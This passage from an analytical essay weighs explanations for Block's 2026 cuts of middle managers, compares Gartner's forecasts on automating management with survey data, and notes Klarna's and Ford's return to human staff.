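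The figures don't fit the simplest version of the over-hiring explanation very well. Gross profit per employee was $519,000 in 2021, fell the next year, then rose to $782,000 by 2024, according to Sulat's newsletter *Block just mass-fired 4,000 people and called it progress*. Block's 2026 forecast and expected growth rate imply gross profit of about $10.35 billion in 2025, or about $1 million for each of its roughly 10,000 staff. By that measure, Block had corrected its over-hiring well before February. It could still have had more staff than its work required, particularly if lending brings in profit without needing many people.

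A third explanation, between the other two, fits the timing best. Block's leaders may have expected AI to take over coordination soon and cut jobs in advance. Dorsey and Botha published their essay five weeks after the cuts, yet they described Block as being in the early stages of the change and warned that parts would probably break. A system that Block was still building cannot have replaced the managers it dismissed in February. Dorsey has suggested as much, saying he wanted to act before the company was forced to.

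Firms that rely on AI too early sometimes have to turn back to human workers. The Swedish payments company Klarna started recruiting human customer service staff again after its chief executive admitted that it had relied too much on a chatbot. Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers when AI tools for quality control disappointed (Bussewitz, 2026). Nobody knows how common such reversals are, and neither case concerns managers. Losing engineers leads to visible faults in cars, but Minni's results imply that the effects of losing a good manager may stay hidden for years, so a firm might not realise which cuts it should reverse.

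Block could have tested its design by removing managers from some teams in the spring and from others in the autumn, then comparing the two groups in the months between. Dorsey preferred a single cut to protect morale. That was a reasonable motive, but the company gave up its best chance to learn whether the world model worked.

### Two forecasts from Gartner

In January 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that software would fully automate 69% of managers' routine work by 2024. This work included filling in forms, updating information and approving requests.

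Gartner did not say how anyone would measure this, but the forecast was almost certainly wrong. In McKinsey's 2023 survey, middle managers still spent 18% of their time on administration. The OECD survey found that tools for algorithmic management were common, but a firm that uses such a tool has not necessarily automated the whole task. Gartner made its forecast almost three years before ChatGPT. Today's agents could probably do most of the tasks on its list, so the forecast was more accurate about what software could do than about when firms would use it. The main delay has been in firms, which have to connect old systems, decide who may approve what and trust the result.

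In October 2024 Gartner predicted that by the end of 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure and eliminate more than half of their middle-management posts. If those organisations employed a fifth of all middle managers, the total would fall by at least a tenth. With less than a month to go, the forecast looks far too high. Block may have cut more than half of its middle-management posts, if the second-hand figure for its management layers is right and posts fell by the same proportion. Amazon, Cloudflare and Coinbase, three of the best-known examples, announced cuts of between 4% and 20% of the staff concerned, and those cuts were not limited to managers.

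Surveys from 2026 also point to smaller and later changes. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 38% of 775 leaders surveyed in several countries by the Conference Board, a business research group, expected AI to reduce the number of middle managers. This is a forecast, and it includes leaders who expected only a slight reduction. Only 4% expected cuts among top executives. Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, told Goldman that the biggest changes were still concentrated in technology firms with sophisticated systems, and that many organisations lacked the systems to automate coordination at scale.
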